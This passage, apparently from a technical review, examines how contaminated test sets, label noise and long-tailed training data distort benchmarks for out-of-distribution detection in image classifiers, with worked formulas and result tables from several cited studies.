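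Another photograph shows a flying fox, which is foreign, with oranges in the background. The transformer again finds the known object, and this is counted as a miss. The ResNet-50 mistakes the flying fox for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence is below the threshold, so it gets credit for rejecting the image despite the wrong guess. The example also shows a weakness in the definition, because a system that accepts the picture and answers "orange" is little help to someone who wants to know which animal is in it.

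The effect on a whole test set follows from a simple sum. Let $c$ be the share of test images that show a known object, $a$ the share of those images that the detector accepts, and $m$ the share of truly foreign images that it accepts. The measured miss rate is

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{measured}} = c\,a + (1-c)\,m$$

A better detector has a higher $a$, which raises the measured miss rate, and a lower $m$, which reduces it. On Species, where $c$ is 57%, a detector that accepted the usual 95% of known objects and no foreign ones would have a measured miss rate of 54%.

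The next table gives the FPR95, in percent, for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The "all" columns use the 400 sampled images, and the "cleaned" columns use only those without a known object.

| Score | Places, all | Places, cleaned | Species, all | Species, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.5 | 39.9 | 66.2 | 40.7 |
| Energy | 48.9 | 26.8 | 65.2 | 34.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.3 | 32.0 | 49.5 | 16.3 |
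| ViM | 48.4 | 27.5 | 58.0 | 26.2 |

Every miss rate falls by at least 19 points. With the Mahalanobis score, the rate on Species falls by two thirds, and known objects account for about 86% of the apparent misses before cleaning. The 49.5% miss rate is also lower than the 54% that a flawless detector would have received. By the formula, the Mahalanobis detector accepted only about 75% of the images with known objects. It wrongly rejected the rest, and each of these false alarms lowered its measured miss rate. Known objects in these images are often small, half hidden or unusual examples of their class, so the detector could be expected to accept a smaller share of them than of ordinary ID images.

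Contamination also hides differences between scores. On Places, MSP and Mahalanobis look equal before cleaning and are 8 points apart afterwards. Only about 150 images remained in that cleaned sample, so part of the gap could be chance. On Species, the gap grows from 17 points to 24, which is too large for chance to explain.

The same arithmetic applies to SSB-Hard, which many studies use to test detectors on look-alikes. A detector whose only errors were its 5% of false alarms would appear to miss about 40% of the set. In tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, however, the best detector on EVA02-L missed only 33.1%. This may be because EVA02-L was trained on ImageNet-21k, which has separate classes for the lorikeet and the rainbow lorikeet. The network may have learned to separate the two, so the detector rejects a rainbow lorikeet even though it is a lorikeet. Miss rates on SSB-Hard therefore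 do not show how well a detector handles new classes unless someone first removes the images of known classes.

Foreign images on the ID side do far less damage. The 655 that Rozumnyi and colleagues found make up only 1.3% of the validation set. If a tester sets the threshold to reject 5% of the supposed ID images, in the worst case the detector rejects all 655. It then rejects only 3.7% of the real ID images, so the threshold is slightly more lenient than the tester intended.

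### Cleaning by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult OOD test set requires a person to look at every image, because an automatic filter would have to solve the same problem as the detectors being tested. They checked the images for NINCO themselves instead of hiring outside labellers. The set has 5,879 images in 64 OOD classes, 35 of which come from the Species dataset.

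They began with the class names. Each ImageNet class has one or more keywords, and an OOD class must fit none of them. For example, the keywords for the orangutan class include "orangutan" and "*Pongo pygmaeus*", the scientific name of the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan still fits the common name, so it cannot serve as an OOD example. The northern elephant seal qualifies because it is not a sea lion by biological criteria; for instance, it has no visible ears.

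They then inspected every image of each class that had passed. To remind them of the 1,000 classes, the screen showed the five that a vision transformer ranked most likely. They removed an image if they could see even part of a known object, if they were unsure, or if the foreign object was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks.

The suggestions on the screen may have influenced the result. An inspector is more likely to notice a known object if the transformer has named it, so the known objects that remain in NINCO may be mostly those that the transformer also failed to name. Inspectors can also make mistakes regardless of the suggestions. When Rozumnyi and colleagues rechecked images that trained annotators had marked as showing no ImageNet class, they found one in about 42% of them. Those images were unusually hard, so NINCO's error rate is probably much lower, but it may not be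 zero.

Detectors ranked differently on NINCO than on the older sets. For one large transformer, Mahalanobis replaced ViM as the best detector, and relative Mahalanobis rose from sixth place to second. But NINCO also contains different kinds of objects, so cleaning alone may not explain the change in ranking. For a fairer comparison, Bitterwolf and colleagues also published the 2,715 images left after they cleaned their samples of eleven older test sets.

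### Labels that no cleaning settles

Some of NINCO's classes are extremely hard for detectors even though their labels are sound. The best detector in the study missed 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers tend to label "sea lion". But a transformer trained on the finer classes of ImageNet-21k labelled 92% of the same pictures "fur seal" and only 6% "sea lion", so the pictures contain enough information to tell the two animals apart.

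A picture of a viola may be indistinguishable from a picture of a violin. ImageNet has a class for the violin but none for the viola, a slightly larger instrument of the same shape. Yang and colleagues point out that people can hardly tell the two apart unless they see them side by side and can compare their sizes. If pictures of the two instruments look alike, any detector has to accept them at about the same rate, so a threshold that accepts 95% of the violins also accepts about 95% of the violas. People labelling the pictures have the same difficulty, so some "violas" in a test set will be violins.

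Other labels are unclear because two class names correctly describe the same picture, and more information about the picture would not settle the choice. An Aqualung is a breathing apparatus, and nearly every picture of one shows a scuba diver wearing it, so "Aqualung" and the known class "scuba diver" are both correct. Many pictures in the class "basin" fit the known class "lakeside" equally well.

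The meaning of the known classes can itself be uncertain. Yang and colleagues consider a classifier that separates dogs from vehicles. It may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, since that is enough to label every training picture correctly. A cat is then either a member of a new class or an animal of a kind missing from training. The labels "dog" and "vehicle" fit the first reading better, but the classifier's behaviour is consistent with the second.

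Yang and colleagues left doubtful classes out of ImageNet-OOD. They started from ImageNet-21k and removed the 1,000 known classes along with every broader or narrower term for them. They also removed everything listed under "organism" in WordNet, because WordNet's relations between living things are inconsistent. For example, "herbivore" is not a broader term for "cattle" in WordNet, although the "herbivore" class contains pictures of cattle. They then spent 20 hours picking classes that a person can tell apart from the known ones, and another 6 hours removing mislabelled images. The final dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

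Leaving out doubtful cases makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but narrows what the test can measure. ImageNet-OOD contains no animals, so it gives no direct evidence about lynxes and black-footed cats. Rozumnyi and colleagues kept animals but left out the 37.7% of their candidates that they could not resolve. A deployed detector cannot skip doubtful inputs. A shop that sorts photographs of instruments and charges more for violas than for violins needs another source of information, such as the measured length of the body, because a better detector would not help.

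### Grading the shift

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose measuring how different a test image is instead of sorting test images into two categories. They see no exact point at which an image becomes different enough to be OOD. They compare this to the sorites paradox, in which taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to turn it into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap.

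Their measure uses the vision-language model CLIP. They multiply the CLIP vector $f$ of a picture or a text by a square matrix $W$ and cut the result in half:

$$fW = (f_{\text{sem}},\, f_{\text{cov}})$$

The semantic half should describe what the picture shows, and the covariate half its style. $W$ is trained to be orthogonal, so it only rotates or reflects the vector and loses no information. The training uses short texts, which are easy to vary. Texts about the same object in different styles should get similar semantic halves, and texts about different objects in the same style should get similar covariate halves. Because CLIP places pictures and matching texts close together, Long and colleagues then apply the same matrix to pictures.

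The degree of semantic shift is the distance from an image's semantic half to that of its tenth-nearest ImageNet image, and covariate shift is measured the same way. Long and colleagues sorted 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21k into eight levels of each shift, which gives 64 groups, and tested eight detectors with a ResNet-50. With MSP, AUROC rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points per level of semantic shift, or almost 40 points from the lowest level to the highest. With GradNorm, which scores an image by the size of the gradients it produces in the network, AUROC rose by only 1.3 points per level.

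They also compared the whole collection with the part that has larger semantic shifts, where they expect fewer labelling problems. MSP's AUROC was 68.0% on the whole collection and 79.5% on that part. They consider this consistent with the improvement that Bitterwolf and colleagues saw after removing known objects.

The figures allow a test of that reading. A detector should separate ordinary ID images from other ID images with an AUROC of 50%. If the pictures with small shifts were simply ID images with wrong labels, and made up a share $w$ of the whole, then

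$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}} = 50\,w + (1-w)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{larger shifts}}$$

All detectors ran on the same pictures, so solving the equation should give about the same $w$ for each. The last column of the table lists the solutions.

| Score | AUROC, whole collection (%) | AUROC, larger shifts (%) | Implied share of ID images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 68.0 | 79.5 | 39 |
| ODIN | 74.1 | 84.9 | 31 |
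| Nearest neighbours | 65.4 | 78.7 | 46 |
| Mahalanobis | 52.3 | 58.9 | 74 |
| GradNorm | 70.1 | 73.0 | 13 |

The implied share runs from 13% to 74%, so contamination by ordinary ID images cannot be the whole explanation. Some of the variation may arise because known objects in the background affect detectors differently. But the pictures with small shifts must also include truly foreign objects that resemble known ones, such as new subspecies of animals. These are hard to detect, so leaving them out raises AUROC. The increase from 68.0% to 79.5% therefore reflects both better labels and an easier test. Long and colleagues do not state which levels they count as larger shifts, so the figure is hard to check.

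Long and colleagues argue that replacing human judges with CLIP avoids the subjective bias of manual annotation, and they call CLIP a fair "referee". But CLIP has biases of its own, and its two halves are not fully separate. The covariate half, which should contain nothing about the object, still identified the right class for 7.3% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. The measure also resembles one of the eight detectors under test, the nearest-neighbour score, because both use the distance to nearby training pictures. That detector's AUROC rose most steeply with semantic shift, by 6.6 points per level, and part of the rise may reflect this similarity.

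The analogy with the heap fits only some of the disputed labels, such as those that depend on how much a hayfield differs from hay. Whether a picture of the sky contains a plane usually has a definite answer, and the people who inspected the common test sets could decide at least 93% of the images they saw. A small shift can also matter a lot. A death cap looks much like some edible mushrooms, so the graded test would place its picture at a low level, but a mushroom classifier that accepts it has made a serious error.

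Grading is still useful for describing a detector. Two detectors with the same average AUROC can improve at different rates as inputs become less familiar, and a user who expects mostly look-alikes can look at the results for the lowest levels. To find out how much the low levels reflect bad labels, people would need to check a sample from each level for known objects, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did for whole test sets.

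### Wrong labels in the training data

Labels can also be wrong in the data that the classifier learns from. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested how this affects 20 detectors that work with an already trained classifier. They used three sources of images for which both correct labels and real human or automatic errors were available:

| Training images | Classes | Source of the wrong labels | Wrong labels (%) |
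|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Three online workers per image, majority vote | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | One of the three answers at random | 17.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | A wrong answer wherever any worker gave one | 40.2 |
| CIFAR-100, broad classes | 20 | Online workers | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-100, fine classes | 100 | Online workers | 40.2 |
| Clothing1M | 14 | Shopping websites | 38.3 |

For each of these six sets, they made two artificial versions with the same share of wrong labels. In one, the errors fall on all images at random. In the other, each class is mistaken for the same classes, and as often, as in the real errors, but the mislabelled images within the class are chosen at random. With four correctly labelled sets, this made 22 training sets. They trained each of three kinds of network three times on every set and kept an early and a final version of each network, which gave 396 classifiers.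 The OOD images came from seven collections, including handwritten digits, house numbers, satellite images and food. All test labels were correct.

When 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC over all classifiers and detectors fell by more than 5%. The next table shows the AUROC, in percent, for five of the detectors with the real label errors, each paired with its best classifier.

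| Score | CIFAR-10, correct | CIFAR-10, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | Clothing1M, correct | Clothing1M, 38% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.3 | 85.2 | 82.5 | 77.6 | 66.0 |
| Energy | 91.3 | 84.9 | 83.0 | 85.2 | 76.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.6 | 90.1 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.1 | 87.9 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 91.0 |
| GRAM | 94.5 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 91.0 | 89.1 |

MSP loses 6 points on CIFAR-10 with 9% wrong labels, and more than 11 points on Clothing1M. Scores based on features lose less on Clothing1M. These figures are optimistic because they show each detector with the best of its 18 classifiers, chosen after the test. This choice also makes the figures somewhat erratic. For example, the best result of the Mahalanobis score on Clothing1M is 4 points higher with wrong labels, although the wrong labels are unlikely to have helped.

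### Why misclassified images look foreign

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues traced much of the loss to ID images that the classifier gets wrong. They computed AUROC separately for correctly and incorrectly classified ID images, each time against the same OOD images. If the classifier's accuracy is $q$, the overall figure is the weighted average

$$\text{AUROC} = q\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-q)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}}$$

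For MSP, the median AUROC on misclassified images was about 50%, so the score separated them from OOD images no better than chance, whether the classifier was accurate or not. If the AUROC on correctly classified images were 95%, a classifier with 95% accuracy would have an overall AUROC of about 93%, and one with 60% accuracy would have 77%. Earlier studies had found that more accurate classifiers detect OOD inputs better. For MSP, this may be largely because they misclassify fewer images, which leaves fewer for the detector to confuse with OOD images.

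Maximum softmax probability (MSP) measures only how uncertain the network is about the label. If a classifier gives a picture of a cat 50% for "dog" and 45% for "cat", the MSP is 50%. A picture of an animal that belongs to none of the classifier's classes has the same MSP if it gets the same two probabilities.

Wrong training labels increase the overlap because they cause more misclassifications and lower the network's confidence in its correct answers. If 40% of CIFAR-10's labels are wrong at random, the probabilities that best fit the training data are 60% for the true class and about 4.4% for each of the nine others. Even a clear picture of a truck then has an MSP of only 60%, which is much closer to the values for foreign images.

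Label errors that follow a pattern do less harm than random errors at the same rate. If people mostly confuse cats with dogs, the network can learn to give lower confidence for those two classes and still give high confidence for trucks. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that classifiers were about equally accurate with all three types of error, but that random errors generally hurt detection most and real ones least. A test with random errors therefore underestimates how well detectors work on most real data.

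Distances between features depend less on which label the network picks. A truck that the network mistakes for a car may still lie close to other training pictures, so a distance score can accept it. GRAM, Mahalanobis, a version of Mahalanobis that uses several layers, and ViM were the only detectors with a median AUROC of at least 60% on misclassified images. None of the other 16 exceeded 55%. Even 60% is poor, and the two scores that use several layers, GRAM and the layered Mahalanobis, worked best with a ResNet-18 and often did worse than chance with the other two kinds of network.

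Stopping training early, when accuracy peaked on a small set of correctly labelled images, improved almost every detector, probably because networks tend to memorise wrong labels late in training. The Mahalanobis score worked better with class averages from the large, badly labelled training set than with averages from a small, correctly labelled one, so an engineer without clean labels can still use it.

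The problem also occurs with larger images and less obviously foreign inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks on half the classes in a collection of birds or of aircraft and used the other half as OOD images. Detection got worse as they added random label errors, and all 20 detectors were poor at telling misclassified images of known classes from images of new species or aircraft models.

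Rejecting a misclassified ID image is a false alarm in new-class detection but the right decision in failure detection, so a design that improves one can worsen the other. According to Yang and colleagues, newer detectors did better on earlier benchmarks by accepting more misclassified ID images, not by catching more OOD ones.

In these experiments, every mislabelled image showed one known class and was labelled as another, such as a cat labelled "dog". The experiments did not include foreign objects with a known label, such as a black-footed cat labelled "lynx". ImageNet's training data may well contain both types of error, since its labels came from the same procedure as the faulty validation labels. Wrong labels may therefore have already lowered the published results for ImageNet detectors, but CIFAR-10 is too different from ImageNet to estimate by how much.

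## Rare classes rejected as foreign

Images of a known class can also look foreign because the classifier saw few examples of it. Collections of real images are often long-tailed, meaning a few large classes (head classes) supply most of the images and many small ones (tail classes) supply only a few each. Detectors tend to reject images from tail classes, but this barely raises the overall false-alarm rate.

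Suppose a detector screens 10,000 ID images and rejects 500 of them, the usual 5%. One rare class supplies 100 of the images, and the detector rejects 60 of those. The false-alarm rate is then 60% for the rare class and 4.4% (440 of 9,900) for everything else. Even separating the rare class perfectly from OOD inputs would raise AUROC by at most 1 percentage point, because the class supplies only 1% of the ID images. The class's false-alarm rate is also hard to measure, since with 100 images the margin of error is about 10 points either way. If the test set had only ten images of the class and the detector rejected six, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

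### Long-tailed test sets

Most experiments use long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, called CIFAR10-LT, CIFAR100-LT and ImageNet-LT. To make the two CIFAR sets, researchers discard training images so that class sizes fall exponentially. With $K$ classes, the $i$-th largest keeps

$$n_i = n_1 \, \rho^{-(i-1)/(K-1)}$$

images. The imbalance ratio $\rho$ is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, and the standard value for both CIFAR sets is 100. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so CIFAR10-LT has 5,000 aeroplanes, 50 trucks and about 12,400 images in all. In CIFAR100-LT, class sizes run from 500 down to 5.

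The test sets stay balanced. The five smallest classes of CIFAR10-LT make up about 7% of the training images but half of the ID test images, so errors on rare classes are more visible in the benchmark than they would be in ordinary use. If a designer sets the threshold using ID images in their natural proportions, nearly all of those images come from the large classes.

### Why small classes look foreign

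A classifier that fits its training data well gives class $k$ a probability proportional to $n_k \, p(x \mid k)$, where $n_k$ is the number of training pictures in that class and $p(x \mid k)$ is the probability of the picture among pictures of that class. Suppose a picture is 100 times as probable under "truck" as under any of the other nine CIFAR-10 classes. A classifier trained on balanced classes gives "truck" a probability of 92%, but one trained on CIFAR10-LT gives "truck" and "aeroplane" 29% each, because that training set has 100 times as many aeroplanes as trucks.

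If a foreign picture is equally improbable under all ten classes, a network trained on balanced data gives each class 10%, but one trained on CIFAR10-LT gives "aeroplane" 40%. MSP therefore ranks the foreign picture as more familiar than the truck. The same bias causes the detector to reject images from a rare class and accept OOD images as members of a large one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023) found both errors in a network trained on CIFAR100-LT. It assigned OOD images to head classes with high confidence and gave tail images higher OOD scores than head images.

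Distance scores have a different problem, because an average of a few images is unreliable. Suppose the features have 512 independent directions, each with standard deviation 1. The squared distance of a new ID image from its true class average then has mean 512, and a threshold of about 565 rejects 5% of such images. If the designer estimates the average from $n$ images, the mean squared distance rises to

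$$512\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

because the estimate has a random error of its own. With 50 training images, the mean is 522 and the detector rejects about 10% of the class. With 5 images, the mean is 614 and it rejects about 90%. Real features do not follow this simple model, so the actual rates will differ, but the error grows in the same way as classes shrink.

The spread of a small class is even harder to estimate than its average. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (Peng, Chen and Gu, 2026) points out that a covariance matrix estimated from $n$ images can describe variation in at most $n-1$ directions. Fifty truck images therefore cover at most 49 of the 512 directions. Sharing one covariance matrix among all classes avoids this limit. But in the networks Peng and colleagues plotted, the feature vectors of tail classes were also 13% to 49% longer than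 those of head classes, which tends to increase the distances for tail classes.

Both corrections were tested on a classifier trained without outliers, with an adjustment for class size. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over several OOD collections.

| Features | Covariance | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original length | One per class | 46.5 | 50.4 |
| Original length | Shared | 45.4 | 54.8 |
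| Scaled to length one | One per class | 77.7 | 72.0 |
| Scaled to length one | Shared | 85.7 | 78.4 |

Scaling the features accounts for most of the improvement, and sharing the covariance matrix helps much more once the features are scaled. The method in the last row is essentially Mahalanobis++ with a small constant added to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. An engineer can apply it to an existing network without any outliers. It did much worse on a long-tailed set of 100 ImageNet classes with other ImageNet classes as OOD data, where the same kind of classifier reached an AUROC of 63.5% and missed 84% of OOD images. The averages do not show how much of the gain was in the tail classes.

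### Outlier exposure confuses rare classes with outliers

Outlier exposure, which trains the network to spread its probability evenly across the classes on example outliers, works well on balanced data. In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested whether it still works when some classes are rare. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR10-LT, and tested both on six OOD collections in which earlier researchers had identified the images that belong to known classes. Their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged as OOD at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images.

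Outlier exposure had a false-alarm rate by this measure of 14.6% on balanced CIFAR-10 and 34.8% on CIFAR10-LT. Its AUROC fell from 96.7% to 89.9%. The five other methods tested also did worse on CIFAR10-LT.

CIFAR10-LT has only a quarter as many images as CIFAR-10, so some of the loss could come from having less data overall, but a further test suggests that imbalance matters more. With an imbalance ratio of 50 instead of 100, the false-alarm rate was 24.7%. Raising the ratio from 50 to 100 removes only about 11% of the training images but halves the smallest class, and the false-alarm rate rises by 10 percentage points.

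Wang and colleagues plotted the features of test images to see where the confusion arises. The OOD images were well separated from every known class after balanced training, but after long-tailed training they overlapped heavily with two tail classes, horses and ships, and not with aeroplanes, automobiles or birds. Because such plots can distort distances, Miao and colleagues provide firmer evidence by measuring detection separately for head and tail classes. For outlier exposure on CIFAR10-LT, a threshold that accepted 95% of head images missed 20.6% of OOD images, while one that accepted 95% of tail images missed 72.1%.

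The network has very little chance to learn what separates a truck from an outlier. Each training step in Miao and colleagues' experiments used 128 ID images and 256 outliers, or about 500 outliers for every truck. Trucks also get low-confidence predictions because they are rare, and outlier exposure teaches the network to give outliers low-confidence predictions too.

Standard corrections for rare classes do not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues combined outlier exposure with three of these corrections, including one that gives rare classes more weight in training, and the false alarm rate stayed between 33.8% and 37.1%.

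### Pushing outliers away from the tail

Wang and colleagues instead added a penalty that separates tail images from outliers in the feature space. Such contrastive training pulls some pairs of images together and pushes others apart. For a tail image $x$, the penalty is

$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{|P(x)|} \sum_{p \in P(x)} \log \frac{\exp\!\left(v(x)^\top v(p)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{a \in A(x)} \exp\!\left(v(x)^\top v(a)/\tau\right)}$$

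Here $v(x)$ is a vector computed from the image's features, and $\tau$ is a temperature. $P(x)$ contains other images of the same class, and $A(x)$ contains all other tail images and the outliers. The penalty is small if a truck's vector is similar to those of other trucks and unlike those of ships and outliers.

The method is partial because it applies the penalty only to the half of the classes with the fewest images. Head classes are already fairly well separated from outliers, and including their many images would draw training away from the harder problem. The method is asymmetric because training pushes outliers away from tail images but does not pull the outliers towards each other, since they show unrelated things. On house numbers, neither restriction alone improved on ordinary contrastive training, but together they reduced false alarms from 15.1% to 12.2%. Results varied by about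 3 points between training runs, so the size of this gain is uncertain.

Averaged over the six OOD collections, false alarms fell only slightly, from 34.7% to 33.4% on CIFAR10-LT, from 68.9% to 67.4% on CIFAR100-LT, and from 88.2% to 87.5% on ImageNet-LT. The network's accuracy on tail classes improved more, rising from 20.9% to 36.3% on ImageNet-LT. Some of that improvement comes from a separate set of layers that Wang and colleagues tuned on ID images alone and used only for labelling.

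The method looks better when measured by the usual FPR95. Miao and colleagues found that it missed 42.9% of OOD images on CIFAR10-LT, compared with 53.2% for plain outlier exposure. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images must accept some of the least familiar ones, many of which are probably tail images, so a method that helps the tail can have a larger effect on FPR95.

### An extra class for outliers

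Miao and colleagues see the even split as part of the problem, because it does not suit a network trained on uneven classes. They give the network an extra class for outliers and use its probability as the OOD score. This change alone reduced misses on CIFAR10-LT from 53.2% to 41.1%. Their full method, calibrated outlier-class learning, adds three corrections:

- Each tail class gets a learned reference vector, or prototype. Training pulls the class's images towards it and pushes them away from outliers and other prototypes, which partly makes up for the lack of examples.
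- Training also requires each outlier to be closer to the most distant outlier in the batch than to a randomly chosen head image, by a fixed margin. This is meant to stop head classes from absorbing foreign inputs.
- After training, the method corrects the logits for class size.

The last correction replaces the usual probability with

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x) - \gamma \log \pi_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x) - \gamma \log \pi_j}}$$

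where $\pi_k$ is the class's share of the ID training images, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction, and the outlier class has $\pi = 1$. In CIFAR10-LT, aeroplanes make up 40% of the training images and trucks 0.4%. With $\gamma = 1$, the correction adds 0.9 to the aeroplane logit, 5.5 to the truck logit and nothing to the outlier logit. This removes the 100-fold advantage that "aeroplane" had over "truck" in the earlier example.

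Together, the three corrections reduced misses on CIFAR10-LT to 30.9%. The adjustment for class size, by far the simplest of the three, reduced them to 34.4% by itself, about two thirds of the total gain. It also raised accuracy on tail classes from 56.5% to 76.6%.

Most of the benefit went to the rare classes. The table gives the percentage of OOD images missed when the threshold accepts 95% of head images or 95% of tail images.

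| Method | CIFAR10-LT, head | CIFAR10-LT, tail | CIFAR100-LT, head | CIFAR100-LT, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 20.6 | 72.1 | 70.2 | 92.5 |
| Extra class only | 22.7 | 52.7 | 67.9 | 82.5 |
| Full method | 19.6 | 34.3 | 66.0 | 77.0 |

Rare classes are still harder than common ones in every case. On CIFAR100-LT, results are poor for both, and the corrections did not help detect OOD images that resemble the known classes. With CIFAR-10 images as OOD data, the full method missed 93.9% of them, close to the 95% expected from random scores.

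### Borrowing information from neighbouring images

The graph-based method in Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025), *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, uses similar images to improve the features of each one. It starts with a network pretrained on another large collection and adjusts the network's normalisation statistics to the new data. It then links every image, including the training outliers, to its nearest neighbours in feature space. A graph network mixes the features of linked images in several steps:

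$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\!\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2} \tilde{A} \tilde{D}^{-1/2} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right)$$

Each row of $H^{(l)}$ holds the features of one image at step $l$. The matrix $\tilde{A}$ records which images are linked, and $\tilde{D}$ adjusts for the number of links, so the product is a weighted combination of each image's features and those of its neighbours. The network learns the weights $W^{(l)}$, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. If an unusual truck has mostly trucks as neighbours, this mixing makes its features more like a typical truck's.

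The next table compares the methods, with all figures in percentages. The figures for the earlier methods come from Miao and colleagues because Udayangani and colleagues' comparison mixes both definitions of FPR95. "Missed" refers to the usual 95% threshold.

| Method | CIFAR10-LT, AUROC | CIFAR10-LT, missed | CIFAR100-LT, AUROC | CIFAR100-LT, missed | ImageNet-LT, AUROC | ImageNet-LT, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
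| MSP | 74.3 | 85.3 | 63.9 | 89.7 | 55.8 | 94.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 89.8 | 53.2 | 73.5 | 86.3 | 68.3 | 91.0 |
| Partial and asymmetric contrastive learning | 91.0 | 42.9 | 73.3 | 79.4 | 68.0 | 82.3 |
| Calibrated outlier-class learning | 93.3 | 30.9 | 78.3 | 74.1 | 71.9 | 75.6 |
| Graph-based method | 97.4 | 10.6 | 85.1 | 50.3 | 74.8 | 82.4 |

The graph-based method has the highest AUROC on all three sets, although it misses more OOD images on ImageNet-LT than calibrated outlier-class learning does. Its accuracy on tail classes is also high, at 88.8% on CIFAR10-LT and 51.2% on CIFAR100-LT.

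Pretraining makes the comparison uneven, since the earlier methods in the table used networks trained from scratch. A pretrained network with plain MSP missed 23.2% on CIFAR10-LT, fewer than calibrated outlier-class learning. The graph's effect also depends on pretraining. On CIFAR10-LT, adding the graph reduced AUROC from 89.8% to 84.3% for a network trained from scratch, but raised it from 91.4% to 96.3% for a pretrained one.

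For the CIFAR experiments, Udayangani and colleagues pretrained on a reduced-size version of ImageNet, which they chose to avoid any overlap with the test images. But ImageNet contains many trucks and ships, so these classes were rare only in the later training. A rare disease or an unusual machine part may be rare or absent in the pretraining data too.

The method also builds a graph from the test images, both ID and OOD, so an image's score depends on which other images are tested with it. In a benchmark, an OOD image has many others like it in the graph, but in ordinary use it might arrive alone, and its neighbours would then all be ID images.

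### Rare diseases as known or unknown classes

The designer of a medical classifier has to decide whether to include rare diseases among the known classes. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) treated rare skin conditions as OOD. Of the 225 conditions in their 14,427 cases, the 26 with at least 100 cases each were ID, and the other 199, some with only one case, were OOD. They argue that there are too few examples to train a classifier on each rare condition, and that techniques for learning from few examples had not helped enough. Together, the rare conditions made up about 20% of cases in the clinical data on which the study builds.

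Guha Roy and colleagues used some of the rare conditions as training outliers and tested on the others. Their network has a separate outlier class for each rare training condition and also learns to distinguish common conditions from rare ones. They report that it detected unseen conditions better than other methods that train on outliers. The test may underestimate performance in a clinic, where the network would have trained on some of the rare conditions.

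*MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026) kept rare diseases among the known classes. The study used images of retinas, skin lesions and colorectal tissue, made the largest training class 50 times the size of the smallest, and withheld other classes as OOD data. Its method averages three classifiers that correct for class size to different degrees and adds a separate detector trained with everyday photographs as outliers. Anudeep and Sundaresan report that it lowered FPR95 by an average of 8.45% for retinas, 13.02% for skin lesions and 36.90% for tissue, compared with earlier methods.

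These averages combine unseen diseases with corrupted images, other types of medical image and everyday photographs, so they do not measure how well the method handles unseen diseases alone. FPR95 also does not measure how many of the false alarms are images of rare diseases.

Whether a rejection is correct can depend on which definition is used. Guha Roy and colleagues count it as a success when a detector refers a patient with a rare skin condition to a dermatologist. If the condition is one of the tail classes, as in Anudeep and Sundaresan's tests, the referral is a false alarm. The boundary between known and OOD classes can also fit poorly with medical categories. In the retinal data, optic disc swelling is a known class, but papilloedema, which is optic disc swelling caused by raised pressure in the skull, is OOD.

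Whether to define a rare disease as OOD should depend on how reliably the classifier can identify it. Even with calibrated outlier-class learning, the classifier trained on CIFAR100-LT classified only 29.4% of tail images correctly. Accepting more of them would reduce false alarms but would mostly produce wrong labels. It is safer to define a disease as OOD and refer the patient when the classifier recognises the disease this poorly. Rejecting a disease that the classifier identifies reliably discards correct diagnoses.

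### False alarms among groups of people

A group of patients can be rare in the training data even when their disease is common. If most training photographs of eczema show light skin, the features of eczema on dark skin may lie farther from the class average, and the detector may reject those photographs more often. The designer can check this by computing the false-alarm rate for each group $g$ separately:

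$$\text{FA}_g = P\!\left(S(x) < \lambda \mid x \text{ is ID and belongs to group } g\right)$$

As with rare classes, the overall rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group.

Guha Roy and colleagues kept the distribution of skin types similar across their training, validation and test data so they could compare detection between groups. They report that their method improved on the baseline in a subgroup analysis. The groups could still have unequal false-alarm rates, since every group can improve while the gap between them stays the same.

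A separate threshold for each group could equalise false alarms, but some of the harm would then come from missed OOD inputs. If the detector is worse at separating known from unknown diseases in one group, a threshold that accepts 95% of that group's ID photographs also accepts more of its unknown diseases. The difference can be large. On CIFAR10-LT, the threshold for head classes misses 21% of OOD images, while the threshold for tail classes misses 72%.

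## Known objects in an unusual form

A detector can reject an object as out-of-distribution even when its class is common in the training data. ImageNet contains many photographs of ostriches, but a network trained on them may never have been shown a drawing of one. If the detector is meant to find new classes, rejecting the drawing because of this change in form, a type of covariate shift, is a false alarm.

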